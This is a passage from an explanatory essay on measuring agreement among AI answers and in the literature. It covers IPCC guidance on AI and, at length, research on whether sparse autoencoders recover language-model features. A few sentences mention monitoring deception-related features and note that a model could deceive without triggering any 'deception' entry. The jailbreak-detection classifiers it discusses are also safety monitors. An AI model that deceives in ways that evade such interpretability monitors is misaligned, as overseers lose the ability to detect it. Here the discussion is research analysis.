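PaperQA2 used models that are long out of date, including GPT-4 Turbo, so its error rates don't describe current assistants. By 2025, Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini all had "deep research" functions that searched many online sources and wrote a report with citations. In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) argues that such tools can find and sort papers but still can't critically appraise a study's quality or adequately weigh conflicting findings.

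The IPCC workshop's organisers go further. In their background paper, they accept that AI can identify conflicting papers and even assess which side has more empirical support in the literature. But they regard the inability to assign confidence ratings as inherent in how AI systems work, and don't expect gradual improvement to remove it. This is more a forecast than a finding, and relying on it would be unwise because the models change so fast. Their more practical concern, supported by a 2024 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, is that few people have tested these tools rigorously. Without tests like those done on ContraCrow, a user can't tell how many contradictions a newer assistant misses.

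The IPCC's guidance for its special report on cities allows authors to use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write the assessment or draw scientific conclusions, and each chapter team must declare how it used AI.

The IPCC also struggles to cover the literature. The number of climate studies published each year is now comparable to the number assessed in the first four IPCC cycles combined. Al Khourdajie notes that the number of studies cited in the reports fell from 60% of the number in the main database at the first assessment to around 15% at the sixth. Some of this drop may reflect a preference for better papers. But author teams also judge agreement from a selection of the literature, and an assistant that screens many more papers might find dissent they missed.

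### How close this comes to agreement

Agreement in published work is the closest substitute an AI assistant can measure for what the IPCC means by "agreement", because it reflects what scientists have concluded rather than what software produces, as a vote share or a comparison of models does. It is also the easiest to check, since a user can see which papers the assistant counted, look for shared data and authors, and search for missing papers.

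A high agreement value is convincing only if the assistant searched widely and dissenting results had a fair chance of publication. The assistant can widen its search by using several search terms and languages, but it can do little about which results get published. Even a thorough search will miss the views of specialists who doubt a method but never write about it.

Low agreement is more informative, provided that someone has compared the populations, definitions and dates in the conflicting papers. If the papers still conflict after that comparison, at least some scientists have published incompatible conclusions. That doesn't show how the rest of the field divides, because two groups can keep disputing the question in journals long after most of their colleagues have made up their minds.

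## One research question put through all four measures

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They disagree about whether sparse autoencoders, one of their main tools, recover the features a language model computes with. An assistant measuring agreement on this question could find it high across its own samples, high across models and low in the literature.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

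When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the same one may be high for several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ is a dictionary entry (itself a list of the same length) and $z_j$ is how active that entry is. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the dictionary to make

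$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the activations, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the entries should mean. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label such as "legal terms".

If the dictionary's entries match the features the model computes with, a safety team could monitor the ones related to deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check whether a model will ever lie. But if the dictionary is only one convenient way of dividing up the activations, a model could deceive someone without activating any entry labelled "deception".

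### Promising features, weak results on tasks

Much of the early enthusiasm came from the AI company Anthropic. Its 2023 study of a small model was among the first to find interpretable entries, including some for DNA sequences and legal terminology, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The study called the entries "a more monosemantic unit of analysis than the model's neurons themselves", as quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). This means that entries come closer than neurons to having a single meaning. It doesn't mean that the model computes with them. In 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

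In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported weak results in detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. They compared classifiers that use autoencoder entries with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful entries would cope better with new jailbreaks because it would pick up fewer coincidences in the training examples.

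The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier with one entry couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 entries could, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is stronger evidence about usefulness than about the disputed claim. As Smith and colleagues point out, the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, so the autoencoder could be working as intended. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, which is more relevant to the claim. The autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent, though the model may not have been using that information. The team made research on autoencoders a lower priority but said autoencoders were still useful for some things, such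 as finding flaws in datasets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, though they didn't rule out an advantage elsewhere. In a blog post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. Earlier studies had reported successes, including removing bias from a classifier, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that each study examined a single example and that they varied in how rigorous their comparisons were.

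### Do the same features come back?

If a model has one true set of features and autoencoders recover it, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same entries. Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values, and counted an entry as shared if it had a close match in the other dictionary. With the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of entries were shared. Even among nine autoencoders trained on a smaller model, about 35% of entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret, so an entry with a clear label may not reappear in another autoencoder.

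Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an old, small language model, and measured how often each entry reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues varied the amount of training data (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared dictionaries of different sizes (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026).

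| Study | Comparison | Share of entries with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two random starts, about 131,000 entries each | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 random starts, about 16,000 entries each | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Training on 50 million tokens and on 500 million | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | About 4,000 entries, each sought in five larger dictionaries | About 70% in all five |

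The percentages conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their entries across training runs. Peng and colleagues' 70% comes from a small dictionary and amounts to about 2,900 entries, which is 2% of the number of entries in their largest dictionary. So a few thousand entries could be very stable while most of a large dictionary changes from run to run.

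Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which features really exist and autoencoders find the most common ones first. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features, under certain conditions no other dictionary can describe them exactly and as economically. They don't prove that activations have this structure, so they tested the theorem's predictions on two embedding models. Those models turn a text into a list of numbers and don't write anything, so the results may not apply to a chatbot.

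Gerasimov and colleagues take a middle position. The entries that rarely reappear tend to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them has little effect on the model's predictions. Although these entries differ individually from run to run, as a group they cover much the same region of the activations each time.

The result hardest to reconcile with the claim comes from a test in which the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so reproducing activations fairly accurately is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features, as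 Peng and colleagues' theory would predict. But the dictionaries had room for all 3,200, so the usual training methods may fail to find features even when a suitable dictionary exists.

### Who is disagreeing, and in what form

The dispute as described here rests on nine studies by eight teams, counting the 2023 and 2024 Anthropic studies separately. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, so these two negative results are not fully independent.

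The form of publication also affects what a search will find. Google DeepMind published its report only as an online post, explaining that the material wasn't a good fit for a paper. Anthropic published its two studies in its own online series. Kantamneni and colleagues presented theirs at a peer-reviewed conference, and the other five studies circulated as preprints. A search limited to journals and conference proceedings would miss the DeepMind post and probably both Anthropic studies, and these include some of the best-known work on each side. This mixture is common enough in the field that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) colour the citations in the overview of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to separate formally published work from work without peer review.

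### Disputes about the word "features"

Some of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses. In the "vehicle" sense, a feature is something inside the network, such as a pattern of activations. In the "content" sense, it is what that pattern represents, such as French cities. Two autoencoders might both represent French cities, one with a single dictionary entry and the other with separate entries for Paris and the rest. Their dictionaries would differ in the vehicle sense but might be much the same in the content sense.

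In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for any subspace of a model's internal representation, whether or not people can interpret it. A subspace can be a single direction or a whole region. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable entries count against the claim if a feature is a single direction, but partly support it if a feature can be a region.

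Whether a model "computes with" a dictionary entry is a question of fact that a definition can't settle. Joshi and colleagues argue that training a sparse autoencoder shows only that its dictionary can reconstruct the activations using a few entries at a time. To show that the model uses an entry, researchers have to change the entry's activity and see what happens to the output. For instance, they can replace the activity of the entries for "Paris" with that for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places the city in Japan but still gives its language as French.

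Korznikov and colleagues ran this kind of test on autoencoders whose entries they had kept close to their random starting values. These scored 0.73, about the same as the 0.72 for normal ones. So even a successful edit doesn't show that training found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

### The four readings side by side

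Suppose a user asks an assistant whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a language model computes with. The sampling figures below are invented.

The assistant draws 20 answers from its model. Eighteen say that autoencoders find interpretable features but that researchers dispute whether the model computes with them. One accepts the claim and one rejects it. The vote share is 18/20, or 0.9. With groups of 18, 1 and 1, the semantic entropy is about 0.39 nats, which is low compared with 3.0 for 20 different answers. The assistant also asks models from two other developers, and their most common answer is the same hedge.

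| Measure | Reading | Apparent agreement | What the agreement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.9 (invented) | High | One model usually says that researchers dispute the claim |
| Semantic entropy | 0.39 nats (invented) | High | The same 20 answers have few different meanings |
| Comparison across developers | 3 of 3 models (invented) | High | Three models usually say that researchers dispute the claim |
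| Published literature | Split (real) | Low | Research teams reach different conclusions about the claim |

The first three readings are high because the models agree that there is a dispute, just as the model in the earlier case answered every time that hydrologists disagree. The assistant makes an error when it reports "high agreement" next to the claim without saying what the models agreed on. A user will then probably think that most researchers accept the claim.

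Three high readings don't make the case three times as strong, because the vote share and the entropy come from the same 20 answers, and the three models may share sources and a trained habit of caution.

A model can agree with itself especially easily by hedging. Suppose it says "researchers dispute this" about 90% of the claims that specialists really dispute and about 60% of the claims they have largely settled (these figures are also invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so if the chance of a real dispute was 50% beforehand, the answer raises it only to 60%. Getting the same answer 18 times doesn't strengthen the evidence if the model's general caution produces it each time.

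The prompt can also change the results. If the assistant allowed only "yes" or "no", the model might answer yes 11 times and no 9 times. The vote share would fall to 0.55 and the entropy would rise to 0.69, although neither the model nor the literature had changed. A reader could conclude that the model has no settled view of the claim, when the prompt had ruled out its more accurate answer that researchers disagree.

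### One score or separate lines

Combining all this into one number makes sense if a developer's software has to make one decision, such as whether to answer or abstain. The total uncertainty score from Hamidieh and colleagues can serve this purpose.

Suppose the other two models' answers divide in the same way as the first model's. With similarities of 1 or 0, as in the dam example, total uncertainty is

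$$1 - (0.9^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.185.$$

An assistant that abstains when this score is above 0.5 would answer here. That is the right decision, because "researchers dispute this" is a correct answer. The score would mislead the user only if the assistant subtracted it from 1 and displayed the result as "agreement: 0.815".

Adding the literature to the score doesn't solve the problem, because two questions can get the same score but need different responses. Suppose the assistant averages its vote share with the share of published studies that support a claim. If these are 0.9 and 0.3 on one question and 0.4 and 0.8 on another, both questions score 0.6. On the first, the model answers consistently but most studies don't support the claim, so the user should read both sides. On the second, most studies support the claim but the model's answers vary, so the assistant should rely on the studies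 instead of its memory.

An assistant can use a combined score internally and still show the user separate lines. Each line should name who or what agrees, and on what. The illustration below shows how the lines might look for the question about autoencoders, using the invented sampling figures from above.

> Published studies provide limited evidence, with low agreement, on the claim that sparse autoencoders recover the features a language model computes with. This rating covers nine studies by eight teams, two of which share authors. The studies differ on how many features reappear when researchers repeat the training. They also use "features" in different senses, so this answer gives no confidence level. Autoencoders find many entries that people can interpret, but in two studies that compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, the simpler methods did as well or better. Of this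 model's 20 answers, 18 said that researchers dispute the claim, one accepted it and one rejected it. Models from two other developers usually said the same as the majority, though they may have learned this from the same sources. This answer does not cover the views of researchers who have not published on the question.

A reader who gave more weight to the reproducibility studies could reasonably choose "medium" instead of "limited evidence". There are plenty of experiments, but most test whether the entries are interpretable, reproducible or useful. Few test whether the model computes with them, and Korznikov and colleagues' results cast doubt on one of the main tests of this.

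Either rating would justify leaving out the confidence level. The IPCC's rules call for giving only the evidence and agreement ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low, or when a quantity is ambiguous, as "features" is here. The statement still departs from IPCC usage in one way. Its "low agreement" describes nine studies rather than the whole scientific community, so it begins with "Published studies".

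The line of narrower findings is more specific than "researchers disagree". Mastrandrea and colleagues ask author teams to decide early where they need to describe a range of views and where they can develop a collective one. They also warn against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning". The hedge in the 18 matching answers is nearly that general, since a model could say nearly the same thing about almost any open research question. A user deciding whether to rely on an autoencoder to detect harmful prompts would learn more from the comparison with simpler methods.
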